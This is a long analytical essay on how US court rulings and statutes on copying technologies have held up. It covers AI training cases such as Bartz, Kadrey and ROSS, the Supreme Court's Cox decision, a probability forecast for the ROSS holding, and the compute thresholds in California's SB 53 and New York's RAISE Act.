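Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library, and in July 2025 he let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books in it met certain conditions. The class covered nearly half a million works. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, damages could in theory have passed $70 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book. Mills dates the approval of the settlement to July 2026.

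Mills also calls the sum a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. This is misleading, because Alsup had already held that the training was fair use. Anthropic was paying for how it got the books and for keeping them, so a developer that buys its books has no reason to regard $3,000 as the price of training on one.

Because the case ended there, the Ninth Circuit never reviewed either part of the ruling. Alsup's holding on training therefore binds no other judge. His holding on piracy has probably affected behaviour more, since a company's lawyers can now estimate the risk in dollars, but no appeals court has endorsed it.

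According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), both June 2025 decisions depended on the evidence before the judge, and the U.S. Copyright Office had similarly concluded in a report that May that some training would be fair use and some would not.

Set beside the earlier holdings, the three decisions look like this:

| Earlier holding | *Bartz* (2025) | *Kadrey* (2025) | ROSS appeal (2026) |
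|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books: copying whole books for a search index is fair | Extended to training | Extended on purpose, distinguished on market harm | Distinguished |
| Sega and later software cases: copying to reach unprotected parts of a program is fair | Extended | Played little part | Distinguished |
| *Texaco*: lost licence fees count as harm | Not applied to training | Not applied to training | Applied by the trial judge, probably not relied on by the appeals court |
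| Staple article rule | Not in issue | Not in issue | Not in issue |

Courts extended Google Books to AI training ten years after the ruling and distinguished it a year later. Training worked in broadly the same way in all three cases, with software learning patterns from copies that its users never saw. ROSS lost largely because its product, the least novel of the three, did something Westlaw already did.

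### The OpenAI suits

The next large test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing combined copyright suits against OpenAI. The defendants have asked him to rule without a trial, arguing that fair use applies "for all the same reasons" as in earlier cases. In its brief of 29 October 2026, the Copyright Alliance asks him to set aside Google Books, the image search cases, the Supreme Court's Java decision, the Sega line, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. It argues that *Warhol*, the 2023 ruling about the Prince portrait, has significantly undermined the precedents the defendants rely on.

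Stein has less freedom than the California judges had, because he must follow the Second Circuit. That court decided both *Google Books*, OpenAI's best precedent, and *Texaco*, the publishers' best. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind him.

Under *Texaco*, the state of the licensing market also matters. The Copyright Alliance points to a string of deals, including the Associated Press's with OpenAI in July 2023, *The New York Times*'s with Amazon in May 2025, and several between record companies and AI music firms. In August 2026 Princeton University Press, which had sued the Michigan copyshop thirty years earlier, announced an AI licensing partnership. This market is much larger than the one the photocopying judges saw, but it has the same weakness as evidence. Some of these companies surely paid partly because they did not know how the courts would rule, and an AI company that wants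 fresh news or a well-organized archive may have reasons to pay even if it can train without a license.

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September, and Sag, who has long defended copying for analysis, thought the department was mostly right. As of 5 November, American courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Plaintiffs have also begun to bring claims that avoid the question. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October and accused it of getting round technical protections on their material, which may be unlawful whether or not the training was fair use.

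### What *Cox* leaves of claims about users

None of these rulings depended on the staple article rule, because each plaintiff accused the company of doing the copying itself. *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says *Cox* probably makes no difference to such claims. *Cox* matters when a user gets a model to produce something infringing and the copyright owner wants the developer to pay. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* says some AI companies face both kinds of claim at once.

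Suppose a film studio tells an image generator's developer that users keep asking for pictures of its cartoon character, and the developer does nothing. Before the Supreme Court's Cox ruling in March 2026, a studio in California could have relied on the Ninth Circuit's "simple measures" rule. Now it must show that the developer induced infringement or tailored its service to it, and a general image generator has many lawful uses. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, predicted that this test would shape the AI cases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Reshapes Copyright Fight* (2026).

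Some products would still fail the test. A company that trained a model on one illustrator's work and advertised it as a way to avoid paying her would be inviting infringement, much as Grokster and StreamCast did. The outcome will also depend on how finely a court may divide a product, since a judge might apply the test to a single feature of a chatbot.

Studios can also argue that the company draws the picture itself, which would make it the direct infringer. *Cox* would not then apply, so that ruling has made it more important to know who makes a copy. Universal and Disney, the studios that sued Sony in 1976, accused the image generator Midjourney of both direct and secondary infringement in 2025. The developers' best answer is *Cablevision*, which held that the customer who presses the button makes the recording. But Cablevision's customers chose a programme that a broadcaster had already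 made, whereas an image model generates the picture from the two or three words a user types to name a character. In *Aereo* the Supreme Court did not accept that a subscriber's click settled who was performing.

Vicarious liability also survives, and AI companies are more exposed to it than Cox was. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and block images, so a copyright owner can more easily show that the company could supervise its users. The owner must also show that the company profited directly from the infringement. On that point, a fee for each image looks worse for the company than a flat monthly subscription like Cox's.

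A developer that lets people download its model and run it at home has no such control afterwards, so its position is closer to Sony's. Picker proposed a stricter test for companies that deliberately give up control, as this developer does, but *Cox* does not include one.

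## How often the holdings lasted and what ended them

For at least ten holdings on photocopiers, video recorders, file sharing, search engines and book scanning, courts or Congress have had to decide whether the holding covers something newer. The table gives a narrow statement of each. Rulings such as *Aereo* that mainly applied or limited one of these holdings appear as outcomes rather than in their own rows. The HathiTrust ruling shares a row with Google Books, which followed a year later. The rulings on AI training are too recent to include.

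| Holding, stated narrowly | Court and year | First successor | Years to first serious test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two federal medical libraries may photocopy articles for researchers | Court of Claims, 1973 | Photocopying by other libraries and companies | 3 | Replaced by statute (1976), distinguished (1994) |
| Sony may sell the Betamax | Supreme Court, 1984 | File-sharing services | 17 | Distinguished (2001, 2005), extended (2026) |
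| Viewers may tape free broadcasts to watch later | Supreme Court, 1984 | Digital home recorders | 29 | Extended (2013), distinguished (2018, 2024) |
| Texaco may not photocopy articles for its files when it could buy a licence | Second Circuit, 1994 | Digital course excerpts | 18 | Extended (2012), narrowed (2014) |
| Napster must remove infringing songs it knows about | Ninth Circuit, 2001 | File sharing without a central directory | 3 | Distinguished (2004), probably overruled (2026) |
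| Arriba may show thumbnails in search results | Ninth Circuit, 2003 | Google's image search | 4 | Extended (2007), distinguished (2013) |
| Grokster can be liable for promoting infringement | Supreme Court, 2005 | LimeWire | 5 | Extended (2010), narrowed (2026) |
| Google does not display pictures stored on other sites' servers | Ninth Circuit, 2007 | Embedded social media posts | 10 | Extended (2023) |
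| Cablevision may run a recorder on its own servers | Second Circuit, 2008 | Aereo | 4 | Narrowed (2014) |
| Google may scan books to build a search index | Second Circuit, 2015 | Searchable television clips | 3 | Distinguished (2018, 2026), extended (2025) |

### Three survivors or nine

Nine of these narrow holdings are still valid, and the other, Napster's, probably is not. The photocopying ruling counts as valid because the Justice Department concluded in 1999 that it still applied to suits against the federal government. Some of the nine, such as the one on selling the Betamax, no longer matter in practice.

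Courts applied five of the ten holdings to the first successor technology: those on Texaco, home taping, thumbnails, Grokster and embedded pictures. A partly different five still affect what people do. Companies buy photocopying licences, cable companies run remote recorders, and websites offer image search, embedded posts and book search. Hardly anyone tapes television now, and the Betamax, Napster and Grokster are gone. Only the holdings on Texaco, thumbnails and embedded pictures pass all three tests.

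The count changes again if one follows the rule behind each holding. Five of these rules are still valid:

- Lost licence fees can count as market harm, at least where the copy is a substitute.
- Selling a product with substantial lawful uses does not make the seller liable.
- Anyone who promotes a product for infringement is liable.
- An exact copy can be fair if it serves a different purpose.
- In the Ninth Circuit, a website displays only what its own server stores.

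The other five holdings are gone or in doubt. The Court of Claims made the publisher prove harm, but the Second Circuit put that burden on the Internet Archive. In 1994 the Supreme Court dropped its presumption that noncommercial copying is fair, and in 2014 it held that making a separate copy for each customer does not make a stream private. *Cox* probably ended the *Napster* rule on knowledge. Courts have not settled whether to read *Google Books* broadly, to mean that only what reaches the public matters.

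| Sense of survival | Narrow holding | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Still valid | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Applied to a successor | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Still affects what people do | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All three | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Nine of the ten rulings are still good law, but only three survive by a stricter measure. An even stricter count would leave only the server test, which no court or Congress has replaced, narrowed, distinguished or overruled, though judges in New York and the Fifth Circuit have refused to follow it.

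The rules did worse than the narrow holdings on validity because a rule definite enough to settle other cases is also definite enough for a later court to reject.

Six of the ten holdings faced their first serious test within five years. Three of the four from before 2000 waited 17 years or more, but this difference isn't enough to conclude that rulings are now tested sooner. The table exaggerates how quickly recent rulings are tested because it leaves out those that nobody has tested yet, and too little time has passed for a 2015 ruling to have waited 29 years.

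How long a holding lasted seems to depend more on which court issued it than on when. All three Supreme Court holdings lasted more than fifteen years before a court narrowed them or declined to apply them. Five of the other seven were weakened within ten years.

### Rulings on other machines

Five lines of cases outside copying machines help to show whether this record is typical. The first also involves copyright, but concerns performance.

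**Cable television.** In hilly areas, early cable companies put up tall antennas and ran wires to homes that could not get a good television signal. In *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968), a case from West Virginia, the Supreme Court held that this did not infringe copyright. It reasoned that broadcasters perform programmes and viewers don't, and that a cable company was mostly helping viewers receive them. In 1974 the Court extended the holding to systems that brought in signals from distant cities. Congress ended both holdings in 1976 by defining "perform" to cover what cable companies did, and gave the companies a compulsory licence.

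The first holding lasted eight years. Federal appeals courts cited the two decisions nine and five times between 1996 and 2022, and cited Betamax 174 times, according to Yelderman's *The Supreme Court's Fragile Copyright Law*.

**Wiretaps.** Federal agents investigating Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, tapped telephone wires outside the buildings he used. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in 1928 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the agents had not conducted a search, because they had not entered his property or taken any physical thing. The Court abandoned that reasoning in 1967 in *Katz v. United States*, after FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device fixed to the outside of a telephone booth. It said the amendment "protects people, not places". The *Olmstead* holding lasted 39 years and ended because the Court changed its view of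 what the amendment protects. Telephone calls still worked much as they had in 1928.

**Phone records.** In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had the telephone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because callers voluntarily give those numbers to the company. Lower courts later applied the holding to email and website addresses. In 2018, 39 years after *Smith*, the Court declined to extend it to 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's mobile phone, reasoning that tracking a person's movements for so long revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers. It left *Smith* in place for dialled numbers.

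The Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, police served Google with a geofence warrant, which covers data on every phone near a crime scene at about the time of the crime. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), *Carpenter* dealt with days or months of records from a phone company, while *Chatrie* concerned a few hours of data from a technology company.

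The Court held by six votes to three that this too was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The justices sent the question of whether the warrant was reasonable back to the appeals court, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The Court therefore extended *Carpenter* eight years after deciding it.

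**Mail-order tax.** In 1992 the Supreme Court held that North Dakota could not make Quill, which sold office supplies by catalogue, collect tax on its sales there. A state could require this only of sellers with a physical presence in the state, such as a shop or warehouse. The Court was following a 1967 decision, though it no longer fully agreed with the reasoning, and it noted that Congress could change the rule. Congress did not, and online shopping grew while the rule was in force. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018) the Court overruled both decisions by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the rule had been wrong from the start and that the internet had made the mistake much more harmful. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that it had been wrong, but would have left the change to Congress.

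**Online indecency.** In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet, partly because most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so the law would have silenced speech among adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas distinguished *Reno*, mainly because the earlier law had in effect banned speech that adults had a right to see, and he noted how much the internet had changed. *Reno*'s wider principle, that online speech gets full constitutional protection, remains.

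These five holdings cannot show how often holdings fail, since each is well known partly because it failed, but they do show how holdings fail and how long that takes. The Supreme Court overruled two of the five and distinguished two, and Congress replaced the other. Apart from the cable rulings, they lasted between 26 and 39 years, somewhat longer than the Betamax and Grokster holdings lasted before courts limited them. Rulings on copying machines don't look unusual by this comparison, although five chosen examples are weak evidence.

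Courts rarely overrule decisions outright in any field. The Supreme Court has overruled its own decisions a little over 200 times since 1789, out of more than 25,000 cases, or roughly 1 per cent. Since the 1950s it has averaged between one and three a year, so it is unsurprising that the Court has overruled none of its three holdings in the table. Counting only overrulings would make nearly every ruling on technology look permanent, because courts usually leave the old decision in place and decline to apply it to the new case.

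### Technology or the Supreme Court?

Copyright scholars have usually blamed new technology for the law's instability. Paul Goldstein's book *Copyright's Highway*, for example, puts Congress about twenty years behind each new medium. In his 2023 article, Yelderman, a law professor, accepts that inventions raise new questions but thinks that the courts themselves add much of the uncertainty. He describes a process with three steps:

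1. The Supreme Court stays away. It accepts about one per cent of the petitions it receives, and it usually waits for appeals courts to disagree. Between 1976 and 2022 it decided only 23 cases on the meaning of the copyright statute.
2. Businesses treat circuit law as settled. The Second and Ninth Circuits decide more than half of all copyright appeals, and other courts tend to follow them.
3. The Supreme Court eventually takes a case and treats the question as new. It gives no weight to how long the circuit law has stood or how much money people have invested in reliance on it.

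Copyright rulings can also last for years and then be overturned when no new technology is involved. In 1977 the Second Circuit held that a film studio could go on showing a film based on a story even if the story's author had died before the copyright came up for renewal. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and studios distributed hundreds of films in reliance on it. In 1990 the Supreme Court adopted the opposite rule in a case about Alfred Hitchcock's *Rear Window*. For more than twenty years, the Ninth Circuit let publishers block imports of books they had made and sold abroad. The Supreme Court twice declined to consider the question, then rejected the rule in 2013.

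In *Aereo*, a new machine and the courts' habits both played a part. The Supreme Court left the *Cablevision* ruling alone in 2009 on the advice of Elena Kagan, then the government's lawyer before the Court. Aereo raised nearly $100 million for a system built to comply with the ruling. An industry-funded study, cited in several briefs, credited *Cablevision* with $728 million to $1.3 billion of extra investment in American cloud computing firms. The appeals court had stood by *Cablevision* partly because businesses had relied on it, but none of the nine justices in *Aereo* mentioned that reliance.

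Yelderman's main evidence against the usual account is his finding that only three of the 26 copyright cases the Supreme Court had decided since 1976 (11.5 per cent) plausibly depended on technology developed after the 1976 Act. Those three are *Grokster*, *Aereo* and a 2001 case about newspaper articles in electronic databases. The 26 include three cases about the Constitution.

The figure depends partly on what he leaves out. He excludes Betamax, because Congress knew about video recorders before it passed the Act, and the 2021 dispute over Google's use of Java code, because such interfaces already existed in 1976. Adding both would raise the share to 19 per cent. The Court has since decided *Warhol*, *Cox* and a 2024 case about damages for old infringements. With those three included, new technology accounts for 4 out of 29 cases, or 14 per cent, by his method, and 21 per cent if Betamax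 and the Google case are also counted.

But this count reflects which cases the Supreme Court chooses to hear, so it doesn't show why rulings fail. Most disputes about new machines end in the lower courts, as Yelderman says. Of the nine holdings in the table that were later weakened, lower courts limited four (home taping, Texaco, thumbnails and Google Books) without the Supreme Court's involvement.

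He also found that the Court overturned some circuit law in 22 of the 23 statutory cases. That is less damning than it sounds, because the Court mostly hears cases on which appeals courts disagree and must reject some court's view whichever side it picks. Also, in 11 of the 22, the only ruling his appendix lists as overturned is the judgment under review. For Betamax, for example, it lists the Ninth Circuit's 1981 decision against Sony, which had been in force for little more than two years and on which hardly anyone had built a business. *Aereo* is also one of the 11, though the judgment there rested on the older *Cablevision* ruling.

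His theory is strongest for cases like *Rear Window*, in which the Court let a rule stand for years and then discarded it. The article gives several such cases but does not show that they are typical of rulings on new technology.

### Does *Cox* support him?

*Cox* came three years after the article and fits most of it. The Supreme Court had left the appeals courts' test of knowledge plus material contribution alone for 55 years. Seven justices then set it aside without discussing who had relied on it. The Court had given lawyers some reason to think the test was safe. Ochoa notes that *Grokster* cited, with apparent approval, the 1971 decision that set out the test.

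Congress had probably relied on the test too when it wrote the 1998 safe harbour for internet providers. In her separate opinion in *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor argued that following precedent is even more important where Congress has relied on the Court's decisions in writing legislation. But she was defending *Sony* and *Grokster*, the Court's own rulings. As one would expect from Yelderman's account, even she did not argue that 55 years of agreement among the appeals courts deserved deference in itself.

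Two facts fit his argument less well. *Cox* concerned home internet access and BitTorrent, so by his own method it counts as a technology case. He had also expected other areas of circuit law to be vulnerable: copyright in fictional characters, the test for copies that are not identical, the conditions of the safe harbour, and the rule that a company infringes directly only if it does something deliberate to cause the copy. He thought contributory liability was on firmer ground because the Supreme Court had already ruled on it in Betamax and *Grokster*, but the majority in *Cox* used those same precedents to strike down the circuit test for it. Circuit law may therefore be even more fragile than he supposed, since the Supreme Court can overturn it by reading its own older cases more narrowly, as well as by ruling on a question for the first time.

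### What limited the nine

The event that did most to limit each of the nine holdings came about for one of these reasons:

| Main reason | Holdings |
|---|---|
| The new use or user was different | Home taping, Texaco, thumbnails, Google Books |
| The Supreme Court took a different view of the law | *Cablevision*, *Grokster* |
| The defendant had behaved badly | Betamax sales |
| Congress wrote a new rule | Library photocopying |
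| The newer system worked differently | *Napster* |

Some of these placements are debatable. *Napster* could also go in the Supreme Court row, because *Cox* weakened it more lastingly than the Ninth Circuit did in 2004. But only one holding was set aside mainly because of how the newer technology worked, when Grokster had no central directory from which to remove songs. More often, judges asked what the copies were for, who was selling them, and whether the owner could have sold a licence. Courts ruled differently on Texaco's photocopiers and NIH's, and on Meltwater's crawler and Google's, even though the machines were much alike.

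Technology still played a part. Without cheap copiers, no office would have sold photocopying licences, and without streaming, there would be no figures on what people pay to watch programmes on demand. New technology changes markets, and those changes give judges a reason to decide differently. The effect is clearer outside copyright, where the justices in *Carpenter*, *Wayfair* and *Paxton* themselves pointed to how much more people now do with phones and the internet.

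The evidence therefore supports a version of the usual account in which technology acts slowly and indirectly. Yelderman has identified a separate, less common but more abrupt cause. The Supreme Court can remove a rule for the whole country in a single decision, whereas lower courts that distinguish a holding usually leave part of it for people to rely on.

He suggests that the Court could take new copyright questions sooner, leave settled ones alone, or give weight to investments people made in reliance on circuit law. Those changes would help with the abrupt failures but not the slow ones.

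### A forecast for 2036

Whether the Third Circuit's 2026 holding against ROSS will still govern in ten years depends on the definition of "govern", which makes a large difference in the table. Here it means that the holding is still valid, that neither Congress nor a higher court has cut it back, and that it still covers the same activity as people carry it out in 2036.

The seven holdings in the table that did not come from the Supreme Court are the closest comparison. Four of them (57 per cent) met the definition ten years after the decision: Texaco, thumbnails, the server test and Google Books. The other three did not, because Congress had replaced the photocopying ruling in practice, most file sharing had moved to networks without a directory, and the Supreme Court had narrowed *Cablevision*.

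Seven cases are too few for a figure that precise. With four survivors out of seven, the 95 per cent interval for the survival rate runs from 18 to 90 per cent. That interval assumes the cases are independent, and they aren't quite, because the same two circuits decided six of them and several cite one another. The estimate also falls under a stricter definition. If a holding fails as soon as any court declines to extend it to something new, only Texaco and the server test lasted ten years, which is 29 per cent.

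The seven holdings are also famous, which biases the rate. A case becomes famous partly because people keep challenging its holding, and each challenge could end it. Obscure holdings often survive because nobody bothers to challenge them. If seven obscure appeals court rulings on copying machines had also lasted ten years untouched, the combined rate would be 11 out of 14, or 79 per cent. Lawyers soon forget rulings that failed at once, which biases the rate somewhat in the other direction. For most holdings, 57 per cent is probably still too low. The famous cases are a fair comparison for *ROSS*, however, because it is the first appeals court ruling on AI training, and AI companies and publishers will go on litigating the issue.

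The other approach is to estimate each threat separately. Suppose that there is a 60 per cent chance of a Supreme Court decision on AI training by 2036. That is much higher than for an ordinary copyright question, but the stakes are large and other appeals courts will probably rule before then. Suppose that the Third Circuit's holding has an even chance of surviving such a decision, and an 80 per cent chance if the Supreme Court stays away. The chance of surviving the courts is then

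0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62.

If there is also a 15 per cent chance that Congress replaces the holding, the result is 0.62 × 0.85, or about 53 per cent. All four inputs are guesses. If the Supreme Court were certain to decide, the result would fall to about 43 per cent.

A reasonable forecast is therefore about a one-in-two chance that the holding lasts. The chance may be a little higher because the judges relied on what ROSS was selling and to whom, so a new training method would not by itself make the holding obsolete. The facts were also bad for ROSS, so even a Supreme Court that generally favoured AI developers could leave the result alone. But the Court can quickly become more interested in a subject. Yelderman points out that it heard about one patent case every two years in the 1980s and more than three a year in the 2010s.

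The odds also depend on how broadly the holding is read. The narrow holding, that ROSS could not copy Westlaw's headnotes to build a competing product, will very probably still be valid in 2036, as nine of the ten narrow holdings in the table are today. The wider rule, that training is not fair use when the product competes with its source, matters more to a developer planning a product. It is less likely to last, since only half of the wider rules in the table have.

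## Whether statutes written for a technology lasted longer

Congress can set a price, which the judges in the 1973 photocopying case thought they could not do, and it can amend a rule without waiting for a lawsuit. Four copyright statutes that it wrote for particular machines are old enough to compare with the ten rulings.

### Two cents a song

The compulsory licence of 1909 has lasted longest. Congress was thinking of piano rolls and phonograph records, but the law covered any part of an instrument that reproduces music mechanically, so Congress did not need a new statute to cover magnetic tape.

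The price became far more outdated. It stayed at two cents for 68 years, while prices in general rose more than sixfold. Congress raised it to 2.75 cents from 1978 and let a separate body make later changes. Even so, the rate stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022.

Another clause of the 1909 Act exempted owners of coin-operated music machines from paying for public performances, unless the venue charged admission. The machines were then arcade novelties. The exemption covered jukeboxes until 1978, long after they had become a large business, because the owners lobbied to keep it.

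Congress extended the licence to downloads in 1995, but a service still had to send notice for each song. A song can have several writers with different publishers, and nobody kept a complete public list of who owned each song. Streaming services offered tens of millions of tracks, could not find many of the owners, and played the songs anyway. Songwriters sued Spotify over this. In the Music Modernization Act of 2018, Congress gave digital services a single licence covering every song, available from January 2021, and set up a collective to find the owners at the services' expense. In February 2021 the services handed over about $424 million in royalties that they had not matched to owners. Makers of discs and vinyl records still use the song-by-song licence.

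The rule that a song's owner cannot refuse a licence once the song is out on record has lasted 117 years, although almost none of the 1909 statute's wording remains.

### The single copy

Section 108, the library exemption that Congress wrote in 1976 after the photocopying litigation, depends on counting copies. That works for paper, but sending a digital file creates several temporary copies, and preserving one requires storing duplicates and replacing them as formats change. In 1998 Congress raised the limit for preserving or replacing a work from one copy to three, and allowed digital copies as long as the public could use them only on the library's premises.

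The Library of Congress and the Copyright Office convened a study group of librarians, publishers and lawyers. In 2008 the group concluded that section 108 needed revising for digital work, and proposed letting libraries make as many copies as they reasonably need, instead of three. It also proposed letting libraries preserve public websites, which section 108 does not clearly cover. The Copyright Office reached a similar view and published model wording in 2017, but Congress enacted neither proposal.

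HathiTrust's scans went beyond what section 108 permits, so the universities relied on fair use instead, and the Second Circuit held in 2014 that section 108 did not prevent them from doing so. Librarians still follow section 108 and the five-copy guideline for single articles and interlibrary loans.

### The law that did not cover the MP3 player

Digital audio tape, which reached American shops around 1990, could make a perfect copy of a CD, and then a perfect copy of the copy. Songwriters sued Sony, and the settlement led the music and electronics industries to agree on a bill. Congress passed it as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which has three main parts:

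- Digital audio recorders must include a system that allows copies of an original but not copies of those copies.
- Manufacturers and importers pay a royalty of 2 per cent on recorders and 3 per cent on blank discs and tapes, which goes to musicians, songwriters and record companies.
- Nobody may sue over the sale of these recorders, or over consumers' noncommercial use of them to copy music.

This was close to the bargain the film studios' bills had offered home tapers in the 1980s. But the industries had negotiated over existing machines and wrote narrow definitions. The Act did not cover computers because people do not buy them mainly to record music. A "digital musical recording" had to be an object holding essentially only sounds, so a hard disk full of other files did not count.

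In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music copied from a computer. The record industry's trade association sued within weeks, because the Rio lacked the required copy-control system and Diamond had paid no royalty. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond in June 1999 because the Rio could copy only from a hard disk, which was not a digital musical recording. The judges accepted that this left a large loophole, but thought Congress had intended it. They added that moving one's own music to a portable player resembled time-shifting.

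The Act failed its first serious test in under seven years. Consumers lost protection too, because the immunity from lawsuits covered only the machines subject to the royalty. When Napster tried to rely on that immunity in 2001, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Act did not cover computers. In 2020 the District of Columbia Circuit refused to apply the Act to car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive, because the drives also held other things. The Act is still in force and requires a royalty on machines that hardly anyone buys.

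### The safe harbours after *Cox*

In 1998 Congress wrote copyright safe harbours for activities instead of machines. They cover online companies that carry data, keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, store material for users, or link to it. A company that qualifies pays no damages for its users' infringement. To qualify, it needs a policy for repeat infringers, and if it stores or links to material, it must also remove it when a copyright owner sends a proper notice.

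The list fitted some later businesses well. YouTube opened in 2005, and in 2012 the Second Circuit held that converting and playing users' videos could fall within the safe harbour for storage, though it left open what YouTube had known about particular clips. The list fitted file sharing less well. The statute lets a copyright owner demand a user's name from a provider without suing first. Record companies tried this against Verizon, but in 2003 the District of Columbia Circuit held that they could not, because Verizon only carried the files and had nothing to take down. Ten years later Cox was also only carrying files, so it had nothing to take down either.

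Commentators now dispute whether *Cox* left any reason to comply. CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* argues that the Supreme Court created a new and much broader shelter, under which a provider need "just do nothing". Mass Law Blog raises the same concern about websites that ignore takedown notices. According to Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court’s ‘Shocking’ Cox Opinion* (2026), Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter called the speed with which the justices discarded the old law "shocking" and said Congress had clearly meant secondary liability to continue.

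The 1998 text gives the majority's view some support. A company's failure to qualify for a safe harbour does not count against its other defences, so Congress must have expected some companies to win without one. But this does not answer the point about incentives, because few companies will pay to qualify for protection from a risk that no longer exists.

The risk has fallen more for some companies than for others. An internet provider that charges flat fees, as Cox does, now faces almost none, but a site that stores users' videos and sells advertising beside them can still face claims for direct and vicarious infringement. The safe harbour covers those claims too, and the Second Circuit interprets its condition about control more leniently than the ordinary test for vicarious liability. Such a site also needs a system for handling notices if it operates in Europe, so the safe harbour is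 probably still worth having for YouTube.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could restore providers' incentive to meet the safe harbour conditions by writing a standard for contributory infringement into the Copyright Act, or could make some of those conditions compulsory. It also suggests first finding out whether providers stop complying, which nobody yet knows.

### Four statutes beside ten rulings

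| Statute | Still valid | Covers the successor | Still affects what people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for mechanical music, 1909 | Yes, much amended | Yes, after amendments in 1995 and 2018 | Yes |
| Library copying, 1976 | Yes | In part | Yes, for single articles |
| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | Yes | No (1999) | Hardly at all |
| Safe harbours, 1998 | Yes | Yes for video sites, in part for file sharing | Yes for sites that store material, little for internet providers |

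Two of the four statutes pass all three tests, if the safe harbours are counted as passing because of sites like YouTube. Three of the ten narrow holdings pass. The ten-year definition used for the *ROSS* forecast also favours the statutes. Three of the four still worked after ten years, compared with four of the seven appeals court and Court of Claims holdings. If one more statute had failed, the statutes would have had a lower success rate than the holdings on either measure, so there are too few cases to settle much.

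The 1909 licence kept up because Congress rewrote it, while the other three statutes stayed largely the same as people's habits changed. In 2018 Congress created an organisation for the licence and decided who would pay for it, which no court can do for a holding. But Congress rarely revisits such statutes. Copyright owners and libraries have waited since 2008 for an answer on section 108.

### The line at 10^26

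California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates the most capable AI models. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer, but most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

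New York's RAISE Act originally combined the same figure with a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to JD Supra. It also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, a method called distillation, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this definition with one that follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's definition has no distillation clause. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

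Four weeks before that date, Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist about how laboratories might slow down together. According to an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run.

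The laws still apply to Anthropic. A commenter on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the word "most" allows for its strongest models being above the line, and training one such model makes a company a frontier developer. But California requires a transparency report only for a frontier model. A company could lead the field with a model below the line and not have to publish a report on it, though it might do so anyway. The rule for counting computation also doesn't mention computing used to generate training data with another model, which is a large part of distillation.

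The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned within weeks of SB 53's signing that efficiency gains could put riskier models under the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the governor signed SB 53 would need half as many by the end of January 2027 and a tenth as many by early 2030. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25. That would offset about four and a half years of gains at the same rate, or fewer years if efficiency is now improving faster, as Kaplan's figures suggest.

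Other measures also have faults. OpenAI's proposal uses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. OpenAI reported a loss of 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for o3. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, 149 to 137, because it had gained so much from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. A limit on the capability score avoids that problem, but a company learns the score only after training.

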